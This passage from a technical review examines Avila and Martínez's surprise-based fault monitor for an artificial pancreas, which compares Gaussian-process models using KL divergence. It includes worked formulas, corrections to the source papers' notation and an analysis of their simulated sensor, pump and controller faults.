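In the 2015 version, Martinez and Avila again compute the policy with a linearly solvable decision process, this time with an artificial pancreas as the example. They add active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its observations match its prior beliefs. To give such an agent a goal, a designer writes the goal into those beliefs. van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch (2020), in *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control*, show how to convert an ordinary cost into a prior belief about the next $T$ steps:

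$$\tilde p\propto\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{k=t}^{t+T}\ell_k(x_k,u_k)\Big).$$

A future becomes less probable as its cost rises, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply. Suppose that the cost of a glucose level $G$ is $\tfrac12(G-5.5)^2$ and $\lambda=1$. The prior for each future reading is then a normal distribution centred on 5.5 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 9 is surprising under this prior even if it was predictable, because the prior describes what the designer wants. The 2009 paper *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* had already proposed specifying control by expectations about the path of the system's states instead of by a value function.

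According to the abstract of the 2015 paper, the monitor uses prior beliefs about optimal behaviour to rehearse the agent's future actions over a rolling horizon, a fixed distance ahead that moves forward with time. It then compares the sequence of state changes observed in a sliding window of data with the sequence it predicted under the optimal policy.

### Whether every departure from the optimum is a fault

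All these versions assume that the cost function captures everything that matters about control, that the simulator responds as the real system does, so a policy that is optimal in simulation is also optimal in service, and that only one behaviour is acceptable. If all three assumptions are true, a lasting departure from the reference is a fault.

The cost function is the easiest part to adjust, since $q(x)$ can be any function and a designer can penalise low glucose as heavily as necessary. The control penalty is harder to justify. In Todorov's continuous problems it penalises actions less where the noise is larger, but there is no medical reason to penalise a given dose of insulin less in a patient with more erratic glucose. The divergence can also give a dangerous error the same score as a mild one. If two Gaussian predictions have the same variance, a change 0.2 mmol/L too low scores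 the same as one 0.2 mmol/L too high, even in a patient already close to hypoglycaemia.

Minimising the average cost can also leave a small risk of a very bad outcome. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extends the method to risk-averse controllers, which accept a higher average cost to reduce variation. Avila and Martínez cite this paper for their cost function but use its risk-neutral form. A cautious insulin controller that kept glucose a little higher would therefore register as a departure from their optimum, although many clinicians might prefer such a controller.

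The match between simulator and patient is the weakest part of the argument. Random fluctuations that are independent from step to step largely cancel out. Over 30 steps, or three hours, their average is less than a fifth as large as a typical single fluctuation. This calls into question Avila and Martínez's reasoning that such fluctuations turn one average patient into a varied cohort, because low insulin sensitivity persists and weakens the effect of every dose. Basu, Kondrup and colleagues write that closed-loop insulin therapy must adapt rapidly to each patient's unique insulin response, and that learning a separate policy for each patient from scratch is often impractical. A reference trained at a sensitivity of 0.5 could give high surprise in a patient whose sensitivity has always been 0.3 and whose controller suits them well.

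There is also usually more than one acceptable behaviour. Todorov points out that a control problem can have several optimal policies with the same cost. His KL penalty removes the ambiguity by favouring the one closest to the passive dynamics. For example, if two routes from a fork to the goal are equally short and the passive dynamics are equally likely to take either, so is the optimal policy. A controller that always turns left arrives just as quickly, but it diverges from the specification by $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats each time it reaches the fork.

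Insulin control allows similar freedom. Avila and Martínez mention a controller that aims for a range of glucose levels rather than a single value, which may prevent dangerous overcorrection. Many dose sequences are acceptable within that range, so a monitor that compares each change with one optimal prediction will assign high surprise to some of them. A high surprise value is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a rise above the normal level for that controller and patient.

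Avila and Martínez reply that designers can build domain knowledge into the reference or derive it from healthy people who resemble the patient, so it need not come from a simulated optimum. Domain knowledge could help a great deal, for example by replacing an average insulin sensitivity with the patient's own. Healthy people are a less suitable standard because a working pancreas releases insulin straight into the blood, while insulin that a pump delivers under the skin acts much more slowly. Even a perfectly tuned pump would look faulty if the patient's glucose after lunch were compared with a healthy person's. Data from the patient's own loop during a period of good control would be a fairer reference, though an alarm would then indicate a change from that period rather than a shortfall from the best possible control.

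Avila and Martínez consider their most important limitation to be the assumption of a "passive" environment, meaning one whose response to the controller's actions does not change over time (this is separate from the passive dynamics). They have systems with several agents in mind. On a motorway, other drivers react to an autonomous car, so its best policy depends on theirs. The specification would then have to describe an equilibrium, such as a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver can do better by changing policy alone. The assumption also matters with only one patient. If the patient's insulin sensitivity changes permanently, the old reference policy may no longer be optimal, and a controller that still matches it could give the wrong doses.

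## How surprise is computed from two Gaussian processes

At each sampling time, the monitor computes two surprise values from the predictions of its reference and observed models. Stepwise surprise compares the two models' predictions for the current step, while windowed surprise compares one model's last $W$ predictions with the other's. The two values are not interchangeable because their formulas depend on different properties of the predictions and take the models in opposite orders.

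### The monitoring loop

The reference model and its policy are ready before monitoring begins. The observed model needs data from the controller under test, so Avila and Martínez begin with a preparatory phase:

1. Run the controller for 200 steps, and record the state, the action and the resulting state change at each step.
2. Keep the 30 most informative examples and fit the observed model to them.

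The monitor then repeats the following steps at every sampling time:

3. Read the action that the running controller chooses, and compute the action that the reference policy would choose in the same state.
4. Apply the running controller's action. The other action never reaches the patient.
5. Predict the state change under the observed model with the controller's action, and under the reference model with the reference action.
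6. Compute stepwise surprise from this pair of predictions. Add the pair to the window and compute windowed surprise from the last $W$ pairs.
7. Add the newest example to the training set if it is different enough from the stored ones, and update the observed model.

Suppose a catheter is partly blocked, glucose is at 9 mmol/L, and the controller raises the insulin rate. The reference model, which was trained only on data from a working pump, predicts that glucose will fall by 0.2 mmol/L over the next six minutes. The observed model was trained on the past few hours, when extra insulin had little effect, and it predicts a rise of 0.1 mmol/L. The two predicted means differ by 0.3 mmol/L, and the surprise formulas turn such differences into a score.

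The preparatory phase is no burden in simulation, where the 200 samples can start from random states. In a patient, 200 samples at six-minute intervals would take 20 hours. Avila and Martínez also found windowed surprise uninformative for about the first 2.5 hours of monitoring, which they attributed to the training set not yet describing the loop's ordinary variability. A window of 20 predictions would take two hours to fill in any case.

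In the printed algorithm, the monitor predicts before it updates the observed model, so a newly measured change can affect that model's predictions only from the next step on. The algorithm also evaluates both models at the new state but with the actions chosen in the previous state. The training examples instead pair each action with the state in which the controller chose it, and an implementation should use the same pairing for its predictions.

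In the 2012 version, Ávila and Martínez computed surprise as the divergence between a prior and a posterior, as in the original definition, rather than by comparing two predictions. The prior over the mean and variance of glucose was the product of a normal and a scaled gamma distribution, and new readings updated its four parameters by fixed formulas. The model included neither the current state nor the action, so it could not distinguish a high reading that was already falling under a suitable dose from one that insulin was failing to bring down.

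### Stepwise surprise

For one component of the state, such as glucose, let the reference model predict a change with mean $m_p$ and standard deviation $s_p$, and let the observed model predict $m_g$ and $s_g$. Stepwise surprise is

$$S_{\text{step}}=\ln\frac{s_g}{s_p}+\frac{s_p^2+(m_p-m_g)^2}{2s_g^2}-\frac12 .$$

This is the KL divergence between two normal distributions, with the reference first. Writing $p$ and $g$ for the two densities, the divergence is the difference of two integrals:

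$$\int p\ln p=-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,s_p^2),$$

$$\int p\ln g=-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi s_g^2)-\frac{s_p^2+(m_p-m_g)^2}{2s_g^2}.$$

The numerator in the second line is the average squared distance between an outcome drawn from the reference prediction and the observed model's mean. That distance comes partly from the reference's spread and partly from the gap between the means. Subtracting the second integral from the first cancels the $2\pi$ and leaves the formula above. The 2014 paper prints the first integral without its minus sign, but its final formula is correct. It also writes "cov" for what must be a standard deviation, so code that uses a variance there would give wrong values.

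In the catheter example, let both standard deviations be 0.1 mmol/L. The logarithm is then zero, and

$$S_{\text{step}}=\frac{0.01+0.09}{0.02}-\frac12=4.5\ \text{nats}.$$

If the gap doubles to 0.6 mmol/L, surprise rises to 18 nats. Changes in surprise are proportional to the square of the observed mean's deviation, although Avila and Martínez describe them as mostly proportional to the deviation itself. A few large disagreements can therefore dominate a plot of stepwise surprise.

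Surprise need not be zero when the loop is healthy. If the means agree but $s_g$ is twice $s_p$, surprise is $\ln2+\tfrac18-\tfrac12\approx0.32$. The observed model has only 30 examples, so its standard deviation will usually differ from that of the reference model, and surprise settles at some positive level. Avila and Martínez attribute this level to the logarithm alone, which would make it 0.69 in this example, but the other two terms reduce it to 0.32.

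If the state has several components and their predictions are independent, the total divergence is the sum of the components' divergences. In the artificial pancreas, the second component is the previous insulin rate, whose next change is the action itself, so the information about the sensor, the pump and the patient comes from glucose.

### The order of the two models

Avila and Martínez describe stepwise surprise as the divergence of the observed model from the reference, usually written $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p)$, but their formula computes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)$. The difference between the two divergences is small when the models are about equally certain and very large when they are not. The table keeps the gap at 0.3 and $s_p$ at 0.1, and changes only the observed model's standard deviation.

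| Observed standard deviation, $s_g$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,g)$, the formula used | $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\Vert\,p)$, the order in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 14.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.85 | 51.7 |

With the formula used, the gap counts in units of the *observed* standard deviation. An uncertain observed model makes the same disagreement look less serious, and surprise falls from 4.5 to 1.31 as $s_g$ grows from 0.1 to 0.5. Of that 1.31, the gap itself contributes only 0.18, and the rest comes from the difference in spread. Surprise doesn't fall without limit, though. For a given gap it is lowest when $s_g^2=s_p^2+(m_p-m_g)^2$, where it equals

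$$\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac{(m_p-m_g)^2}{s_p^2}\right),$$

or 1.15 nats in this example.

The opposite order measures the gap between the means in units of the *reference* standard deviation. This gap contributes 4.5 nats in every row, and any mismatch in spread adds to that.

The monitor is likely to encounter the situation in the last row of the table. When a fault pushes the loop into states it has not visited recently, the observed model has no relevant examples and returns to its default, a predicted change of zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If the reference model predicts a change of 0.3 there, the label's order would give 51.7 nats, nearly all of it due to the observed model's lack of data on these states. The formula used gives 1.85. If the gap persists as relevant examples arrive and $s_g$ shrinks to 0.1, surprise rises to 4.5, whereas with the label's order it would peak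 at 51.7 and then fall to 4.5. The formula used is probably the better choice for a monitor with so few training examples, despite the mislabelled equation. Its drawback is that it gives low scores to real disagreements while the observed model is still uncertain.

Stepwise surprise puts the reference first in the KL divergence, as does the paper's general definition of surprise. By the earlier result on performance loss, the loss from a wrong choice of actions is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p^*)$, which puts the observed behaviour first. Because the order differs, stepwise surprise does not estimate this loss, even when the controller's choice of actions is the only thing wrong.

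### Twin Gaussian processes

Stepwise surprise fluctuates strongly because each value depends on a single pair of predictions. Avila and Martínez considered it too noisy to show gradual deterioration, so they added a second measure that uses a whole sequence. They took its formula from *Twin Gaussian Processes for Structured Prediction* (Bo and Sminchisescu, 2009), a paper on reconstructing three-dimensional human poses from camera images.

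The method assumes that similar images show similar poses. It builds one kernel matrix from the images, with entries close to 1 for pairs that look alike, and another from the poses in the same way. Each matrix is the covariance of a normal distribution with mean zero. The pose in a new image is unknown, so the method searches for the pose that minimizes the KL divergence between the two distributions. On a standard benchmark, the average error was about 5 cm per body marker.

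The monitor's surprise score is the divergence that Bo and Sminchisescu minimised. The monitor computes both matrices from state changes that are already available, so it does not need to minimise anything.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the $i$-th state change in the observed window. The matrix for that window has entries

$$(K_g)_{ij}=\exp\left(-\gamma\,(\Delta_i-\Delta_j)^2\right)+\lambda\,\delta_{ij},$$

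and $K_p$ has the same form for the reference window. This is the same kernel as in the regression, but it now compares state changes with each other instead of comparing states and actions. An entry of $K_g$ records whether the loop changed by similar amounts at two moments. Windowed surprise is

$$S_{\text{win}}=-\frac N2-\frac12\ln|K_g|+\frac12\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(K_gK_p^{-1}\right)+\frac12\ln|K_p| ,$$

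where $|K|$ is the determinant of a matrix, $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of its diagonal entries and $N$ is the number of changes in the window.

A window of two changes is small enough to work by hand. Take $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. Suppose that the two changes in the reference window differ by 0.1 mmol/L and the two in the observed window differ by 1.0. The kernel values are $e^{-0.01}\approx0.990$ and $e^{-1}\approx0.368$, so

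$$K_p=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.990\\0.990&1.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_g=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.368\\0.368&1.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinants are 0.230 and 1.075, and the trace of $K_gK_p^{-1}$ is 7.36. Therefore

$$S_{\text{win}}\approx-1-0.036+3.680-0.735\approx1.91\ \text{nats}.$$

Each matrix describes a pair of random numbers whose sum and difference (each divided by $\sqrt2$) are independent. The variance of the difference is $1.1-0.990=0.11$ under the reference matrix and $1.1-0.368=0.73$ under the observed one, more than six times as large. This mismatch accounts for 1.88 of the 1.91 nats, and the sum accounts for the other 0.03. The score is high because the observed predictions vary much more between the two moments than the reference predictions, which hardly vary.

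Swapping the two windows, so that the reference changes are far apart and the observed ones close together, gives only 0.56 nats. Windowed surprise therefore reacts more strongly when the loop becomes more erratic than when it becomes steadier, which is usually what a safety monitor needs. The formula puts the observed model first, the opposite of stepwise surprise, and here the paper's label is right. Bo and Sminchisescu tried both orders in their own problem. On a test curve where one input had three possible outputs, the monitor's order had a single minimum, while the reverse order had three. The monitor's order was also more reliable for human poses, but they consider the choice dependent on the problem.

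Windowed surprise does not equal the performance loss of optimal control, whichever order the two distributions are compared in. That loss is derived by comparing the probabilities of next states, whereas the normal distributions here have kernel matrices as covariances and describe how similar the changes in a window are.

### What the windowed measure depends on

The score depends strongly on the noise setting $\lambda$. Without it, two nearly equal reference changes would produce an almost singular matrix, and surprise would become very large. In the two-change example, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the score from 1.91 to 13.9 nats on the same glucose data.

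The kernel width matters just as much. With $\gamma=1$, changes that differ by 0.1 and by 0.3 mmol/L have kernel values of 0.99 and 0.91, so the measure is barely sensitive to the size of the difference. If the reference changes are 0.1 mmol/L apart and the observed ones 0.3 mmol/L apart, the score is 0.08 nats with $\gamma=1$ and 0.66 nats with $\gamma=10$. Glucose typically changes by tenths of a mmol/L in six minutes, so a width that suits glucose levels may be far too coarse for glucose changes. Scores are comparable between patients or devices only if both settings are the same.

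The formula uses neither the predicted standard deviations $s_p$ and $s_g$ nor the averages of the two windows. It depends only on differences within each window, so the windowed measure can't detect some faults, however large they are.

The formula doesn't support Avila and Martínez's claim that the two measures become similar for small windows. When the window contains only one change, both matrices are the single number $1+\lambda$, so windowed surprise is exactly zero whatever the models predict. No general relation between the formulas guarantees their other expectation, that the average of stepwise surprise over some period will be close to the windowed value. A rise in one measure is a reasonable prompt to check the other, but the two measures are not on a common scale.

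Their description also doesn't make clear whether the observed window holds measured state changes or model estimates. The text refers to observed state differences, but the algorithm fills both windows with the models' estimates. Measured changes reflect a sudden event immediately but contain sensor noise. Estimates from the observed model are smoother, but they reflect the event only after that model has stored some new examples. In the 2015 successor, Martinez and Avila compare the sequence of state changes in a window of sampled data with the sequence predicted under the optimal policy, which suggests that one of the two windows holds measured changes.

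The word "estimate" is also ambiguous. The algorithm writes each estimate with the symbol for a draw from a distribution, but the monitor presumably uses the predicted mean. If it drew random values, two identical models would produce different windows, and surprise would be positive from the draws alone.

The notation for the window runs from step $k-W$ to step $k$, which is $W+1$ changes, but the text describes the last $W$. Either choice works as long as $N$ equals the number of rows in the matrices. If $N$ is one too small, two identical windows score 0.5 instead of zero. Bo and Sminchisescu could ignore such a constant because it doesn't move the minimum they were searching for, but it matters in a monitor that reports the value itself.

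The windowed formula can cover all components of a larger system with a single score. If each $\Delta_i$ is a vector, the squared difference becomes a squared distance between vectors and nothing else changes. The components need units that give them similar numerical ranges, because otherwise the one with the largest range will dominate the distance.

### Choosing the window length

Avila and Martínez tried windows of 10, 20 and 30 changes, or one, two and three hours. The curve became smoother and less sensitive as the window grew. They describe the choice as a compromise between detecting an event quickly and characterising a gradual shift properly, and they used 20 for their main comparison of variability levels. In the car simulation, they used a window of 30 and a training set of 50. With a time step of 0.05, that window covers only 1.5 units of simulated time, so a sensible number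 of samples depends on how fast the system moves.

The delay comes from data in the window that predate the fault. Thirty minutes after a fault begins, at most five changes in the window can reflect it, which is half of a window of 10 but only a sixth of a window of 30. If the window contains estimates, the delay is longer because the observed model must also learn the new behaviour.

It would be natural to suppose that a long window also dilutes a single bad value, as an ordinary moving average does. Windowed surprise is a total, however, and behaves differently. Consider an idealised case in which all the reference changes are equal, all but one of the observed changes are equal, and the odd one is so far away that its kernel value with the others is practically zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, the score is

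| Window length | Surprise from one odd change (nats) | Time the change stays in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 1 hour |
| 20 | 8.3 | 2 hours |
| 30 | 8.5 | 3 hours |

The longer window keeps the full effect of the odd change for longer. Its curve looks smoother because each step replaces a smaller share of the entries. In real data, the ordinary mismatches between the two windows also add up over more entries, so the normal level of surprise can rise with $W$. An alarm threshold chosen for one window length will therefore not suit another.

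### Selecting the training examples

The 30 examples used to train the observed model are separate from the $W$ changes in the window, even when $W$ is also 30. Avila and Martínez choose the examples by sparsification, a procedure that keeps a small and varied set. Training on the latest 30 examples would be simpler, but in steady operation most new examples nearly repeat old ones, and a model trained on near-copies predicts badly as soon as the loop moves elsewhere.

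*The Kernel Recursive Least Squares Algorithm* (Engel, Mannor and Meir, 2003) presents a regression method that stores an example only if the stored ones cannot already approximate it. The method never deletes examples, so the number it ends up storing depends on the data. *Incremental Online Sparsification for Model Learning in Real-time Robot Control* (Nguyen-Tuong and Peters, 2011) adds a fixed limit on that number and a rule for replacing old examples, and the monitor uses this version.

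The test for a new example $d$ is

$$\delta=k(d,d)-k_d^{\top}K^{-1}k_d ,$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix of the stored examples and $k_d$ contains the kernel values between them and $d$. Geometrically, $\delta$ is the squared distance from the new example to the nearest combination of stored examples, in the space of features that the kernel defines. The formula is identical to the one for the variance of a Gaussian-process prediction. An example is worth storing, by this test, where a model trained on the stored examples would be uncertain. The monitor stores it if $\delta$ exceeds a cut-off $\eta$, which Avila and Martínez set to 0.5.

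The description of an example, $d=(x,u,\Delta x)$, includes its outcome as well as its input. Engel and colleagues used the input alone, so their test could not have detected an unfamiliar result from a familiar dose in a familiar state. Adding the outcome is essential for a fault monitor because it must detect such results.

With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the two training examples from the regression exercise gave a predicted rise of 0.27 mmol/L from a glucose level of 8.5 with the insulin rate unchanged. The table shows what happens to a new example from that state, depending on what glucose actually did.

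| Observed change (mmol/L) | $\delta$ | Stored if $\eta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.20 | No |
| −0.3 | 0.42 | No |
| −0.5 | 0.55 | Yes |
| −1.5 | 0.95 | Yes |

The monitor stores the last two outcomes. It discards the first, which is close to the prediction, and the fall of 0.3, although that is more than half a millimole below the prediction. With these settings, an example with just one stored neighbour must differ from it by about 0.8 units to be stored, and six-minute glucose changes seldom differ by that much. The catheter fault, with its gap of 0.3, would enter the observed model mainly through the unusual glucose levels and insulin rates it eventually causes.

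Choosing suitable units would help, because the kernel as printed has a single width. A difference of 1 mmol/L in glucose therefore counts as much as 1 mU/min of insulin or 1 mmol/L in the six-minute change. The basal insulin rate in the simulations is about 17 mU/min, so insulin could easily dominate the test. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters allow a separate width for every quantity. Giving the state change a narrower width would make the test more sensitive to altered outcomes but would also mean storing more noise.

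The cut-off $\eta$ only selects training data. An example with $\delta>\eta$ does not mean that anything is wrong. A patient who eats an unusually large lunch will produce several such examples even when every device is working. The alarm threshold is separate and applies to surprise, which the monitor computes afterwards from the two models' predictions. Raising $\eta$ makes the stored set more varied. When Avila and Martínez selected 30 of 200 simulated states, a cut-off of 0.9 spread the selection over a wider area than a cut-off of 0.1.

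### Replacing old examples

Once the set contains 30 examples, every new one displaces an old one. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters give each stored example the score

$$\delta_i\,\exp\left(-\frac{(t-t_i)^2}{2h}\right)$$

and delete the example with the lowest. Here $\delta_i$ measures how poorly the *other* stored examples approximate this one, $t_i$ is the time at which it entered the set, and $h$ controls how quickly it loses value with age. With a very small $h$, age decides almost everything and the set behaves like a window of recent data. With a very large $h$, only variety counts.

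The method comes from robotics, where time limits are much tighter. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters ran it on a robot arm that delivered 500 samples per second, with at most 300 stored examples and a cut-off of 0.01. In one minute, 30,000 samples arrived, and the method filled the set and then updated it about 700 times. When they hung a heavy water bottle on the arm, the model learned the new load and the arm returned to its intended path. An artificial pancreas has six minutes between readings, so it could handle far more than 30 examples. The set is kept that small to help the model adapt rather than to save computing time.

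Surprise rose sooner after an increase in variability with the selected set than with the latest 30 states. The two aims of the selection still conflict. Keeping an old but unusual example is sensible for a robot's model, which has to cover every position the robot may return to. But a monitor must track how the loop behaves now, and an example from before the fault no longer describes that behavior.

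The treatment of outliers is the weakest part of the scheme. Avila and Martínez present sparsification partly as a way to keep outliers from corrupting the model, but the test makes outliers more likely to be stored. A faulty reading that suggests a sudden fall of 1.5 mmol/L has a $\delta$ of 0.95 in the table above, so the monitor stores it while rejecting ordinary readings. Its isolation also protects it from deletion. If $h=200$, with time counted in steps, and the outlier keeps its $\delta_i$ of 0.95, its score takes about 25 steps, or two and a half hours, to fall below that of a new but redundant example with a $\delta_i$ of 0.2.

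Nguyen-Tuong and Peters mention that an additional penalty in the calculation of $\delta$ could reduce the influence of outliers. They left it out because outliers had caused them no serious trouble on the robot. When there are 30 examples and the readings come from a glucose sensor under the skin, it would be sensible to check separately for implausible readings before they reach the training set. The check would have to be cautious, because a real and dangerous fall in glucose can look much like an outlier for the first reading or two.

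## What the simulated tests showed

Avila and Martínez tested the monitor by breaking a simulated artificial pancreas in eight ways and recording glucose and surprise. Surprise rose in all six tests for which they describe it. But they set no alarm threshold, so the tests cannot show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm or miss a fault.

### The simulated day

Each simulation ran for 24 hours and produced a glucose reading every six minutes, or 240 readings in all. At hour 12, Avila and Martínez changed one parameter and left the others at their reference values. (The paper gives hour 12 for the patient and sensor faults. It presumably applies to the controller and pump faults as well.)

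The simulated tests used three controllers. The first was the learned GPRL policy, which is also the source of the specification. The second was a PID controller with a glucose target of 5.5 mmol/L. The third was a fuzzy PID controller, which looks up the insulin dose in a table of glucose ranges. The ranges overlap, so a reading can belong partly to two of them and the dose changes smoothly between them. It also adds insulin if glucose has been high over the past two hours, gives an extra dose if the last five readings rise quickly, and stops the pump below 3 mmol/L.

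Avila and Martínez chose the two PID designs as examples of imperfect control, citing a human experiment in which average glucose under a PID controller was about the same as under standard insulin therapy. This choice affects how to read every result, because a PID loop differs from the learned reference even before a fault occurs.

The timing of the meals may matter too, because neither Gaussian process has an input for food still in the gut, and a large meal might raise surprise on its own. If hour 0 is midnight, the patient eats only 63 of the day's 251 grams of carbohydrate before the fault, and the 63-gram lunch comes half an hour after it. In the 2012 study the same meal schedule started at 5 a.m., which would put the fault at 5 p.m., two and a half hours before dinner, and make the overlap with meals less of a problem. The 2014 paper doesn't say which clock it uses, and its commentary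 doesn't mention a fault-free run through the second half of the day, which would show whether the meals alone raise surprise.

### Surprise before the fault

Windowed surprise was uninformative for about the first 2.5 hours, while the observed model was learning the loop's ordinary variability. That leaves 9.5 hours, or 95 readings, as a baseline in each run. During the baseline, surprise was nearly constant but above zero, even when the patient's variability was the same as in the reference.

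Avila and Martínez found that differences between controllers were harder to see in stepwise surprise, and they relied mainly on the windowed measure to judge whether a loop had deteriorated.

A baseline of 95 readings contains fewer than five non-overlapping windows of 20 changes, so it is hard to estimate the normal spread of windowed surprise from a single run.

### Changes in the patient

The table lists the eight faults. "Not discussed" means that the paper's commentary on that test covers glucose only.

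| Fault | Change | Glucose | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher variability (σ) | 0.10 to 0.15, 0.25 or 0.50 | More erratic | Rose, and more for larger σ |
| Lower insulin sensitivity | 0.5 to 0.1 | Fell less after each dose | Not discussed |
| Higher insulin sensitivity | 0.5 to 0.9 | Too low under the PID designs | Not discussed |
| Sensor calibration error | 2% to 10% | Controller acted on wrong readings | Rose |
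| Sensor lag | 5 to 20 minutes | Controller acted on old readings | Rose |
| Excessive PID gain | 12 to 30 | Too low | Rose |
| Capped dose, fuzzy PID | At most 4 units per hour | Too high | Rose |
| Blocked catheter | Dose cut by or to 20% | "Unacceptable values" | Rose quickly |

The variability test has the most detailed results. Windowed surprise rose clearly even for the smallest change, when σ, which scales the random term, went from 0.10 to 0.15. The paper doesn't give the random term's time unit, but the model's other rates are per hour. If the random term is too, σ = 0.10 adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.03 mmol/L at each six-minute step, σ = 0.15 adds 0.05 and σ = 0.50 adds 0.16. If the unit were minutes, σ = 0.50 would add 1.2 mmol/L per step, and no controller that gives insulin under the skin could keep up. Detecting a difference of 0.02 mmol/L would be impressive,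 but a real sensor that rounds to 0.1 mmol/L would hide much of it.

At σ = 0.50, control deteriorated quickly under all three controllers. The learned controller still kept glucose within the normal range, although Avila and Martínez say that its loop also degraded somewhat. An ordinary glucose alarm would not have sounded in that run, so a surprise monitor could be most useful in cases like this. But a patient might reasonably call its alarm false, since nothing harmful had happened. The commentary doesn't report how far surprise rose for the learned controller.

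Another run at σ = 0.50, the one that compared selected training examples with the latest 30, did lead to hypoglycaemia. Surprise began to rise soon after the change, peaked at the hypoglycaemic event and then fell quickly as glucose returned to normal. Nothing in the paper suggests σ had returned to 0.10 by then. Divergence from a fixed reference can stay high throughout a fault, but here it seems to have followed the glucose excursion more closely than the underlying cause. Someone checking the monitor at the end of the day might have concluded that the problem was over.

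Insulin sensitivity in these tests is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the effect of insulin on muscle and fat. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts that effect to a fifth, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles it. At 0.9 the two PID designs gave too much insulin and glucose fell too low, while the learned controller's loop was unaffected. This is some evidence that the learned policy is robust, but it is little help in judging the monitor, because Avila and Martínez do not discuss the surprise values.

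### Faults in the sensor, controller and pump

A sensor fault gives the controller and the monitor the same wrong readings. The simulated sensor lags behind blood glucose. If glucose is falling steadily by 3 mmol/L per hour, a five-minute lag makes the reading 0.25 mmol/L too high, and a 20-minute lag makes it 1 mmol/L too high. With the 20-minute lag, a patient could be at 3.5 mmol/L and falling while the controller is still dosing for 4.5 mmol/L.

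The calibration fault is milder than it sounds. A sensor that always read 10% too high would lead a PID controller to hold true glucose at 5.0 mmol/L instead of 5.5, which is harmless. The simulated error varies over time, so its effect is less predictable. Avila and Martínez report that surprise increased in both sensor tests as the loop moved away from optimal behaviour, but they don't say by how much.

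The controller fault was an increase in the PID controller's proportional gain from 12 to 30. At a glucose level of 9 mmol/L, the proportional term therefore added 105 mU/min of insulin to the basal rate instead of 42. Because insulin acts slowly, the controller could not correct the excess in time, and the simulated patient became hypoglycaemic.

The fault in the fuzzy controller had the opposite effect. A cap of 4 units per hour, or about 67 mU/min, halved the effect of its proportional action, and glucose stayed too high. Surprise rose clearly in both tests, whereas a simple alarm for low glucose would have missed the second fault. Because surprise rose in both, its value alone doesn't indicate whether the patient needs more insulin or less.

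The catheter test is the hardest to interpret. The paper describes the delivered dose as "reduced significantly (say, 20%)" compared with the dose the controller ordered, which could mean that the pump still delivers 80% of the dose or that it delivers only 20%. If it delivers 80%, the controller can make up the loss by ordering 25% more. If it delivers 20%, the controller has to order five times as much, which is a far more serious fault and much easier to detect. The literal wording favours the first reading, but the unacceptable glucose levels fit the second better. Avila and Martínez say that surprise revealed the fault quickly, but they don't give the delay in minutes. They simulated the blockage but not the sudden release of insulin that can follow it.

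### The car on the hill

In the car simulation, Avila and Martinez tested two kinds of fault with a window of 30 state changes. In one, they raised the noise parameter σ from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 1.0. In the other, which they describe as an actuator failure, they replaced the optimal policy with random forces between −1 and 1 from sample 100 to sample 150.

The researchers report that windowed surprise clearly revealed the degradation in the noise tests. They don't say in the text whether it also revealed the random forces, which were a much smaller fault. With a time step of 0.05, noise changes the car's velocity per step by about 0.02 at σ = 0.1, 0.11 at σ = 0.5 and 0.22 at σ = 1.0. Random forces drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 change it by only about 0.03, although the car also loses the forces that the optimal policy would have applied.

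The random-force test has a cleaner baseline than the pancreas tests because the car presumably followed the optimal policy until sample 100, so the loop matched its specification until the fault began. The fault also ended, so we can work out how long the monitor takes to recover. The window is full of faulty steps by about sample 130, and the last of them leaves it around sample 180, so surprise can stay high for 30 samples after the car is working again. The observed model's training set may keep faulty examples even longer.

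### Judging the loop with an error grid

A year before the main paper, *Anomaly Detection in the Artificial Pancreas* (Avila and Martínez, 2013) tried another way to compare a running loop with its expected behaviour, using the Clarke error grid, a 1987 chart for checking glucose meters. Each point pairs a meter reading with a laboratory measurement of the same blood, and the zones reflect what the error would mean for treatment. Zone A readings are within 20% of the reference. Zone B readings are further off but would not necessarily lead to wrong treatment. Zone C stands for unnecessary treatment, zone D for a dangerous failure to notice high or low glucose, and zone E for mistaking one for the other.

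The adapted version replaces the laboratory measurement with a prediction. A Gaussian process uses the past hour of glucose levels and the previous insulin dose to predict the next glucose level under the optimal policy. Each prediction then becomes an input to the next, which produces a predicted curve for the day. If the loop is working well, the sensor readings should stay close to this curve.

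Avila and Martínez applied the grid to 240 readings for each combination of two variability levels, two calibration errors and two sensor lags. They counted zone A as accurate, zone B as benign, and zones C to E as inaccurate.

| σ | Calibration error | Sensor lag | Accurate | Benign | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 5 min | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 20 min | 53.5% | 46.5% | 0% |
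| 0.10 | 20% | 5 min | 32.1% | 67.9% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 20 min | 29.6% | 70.4% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 5 min | 36.6% | 61.4% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 20 min | 33.6% | 64.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 5 min | 15.1% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20 min | 14.1% | 78.7% | 7.2% |

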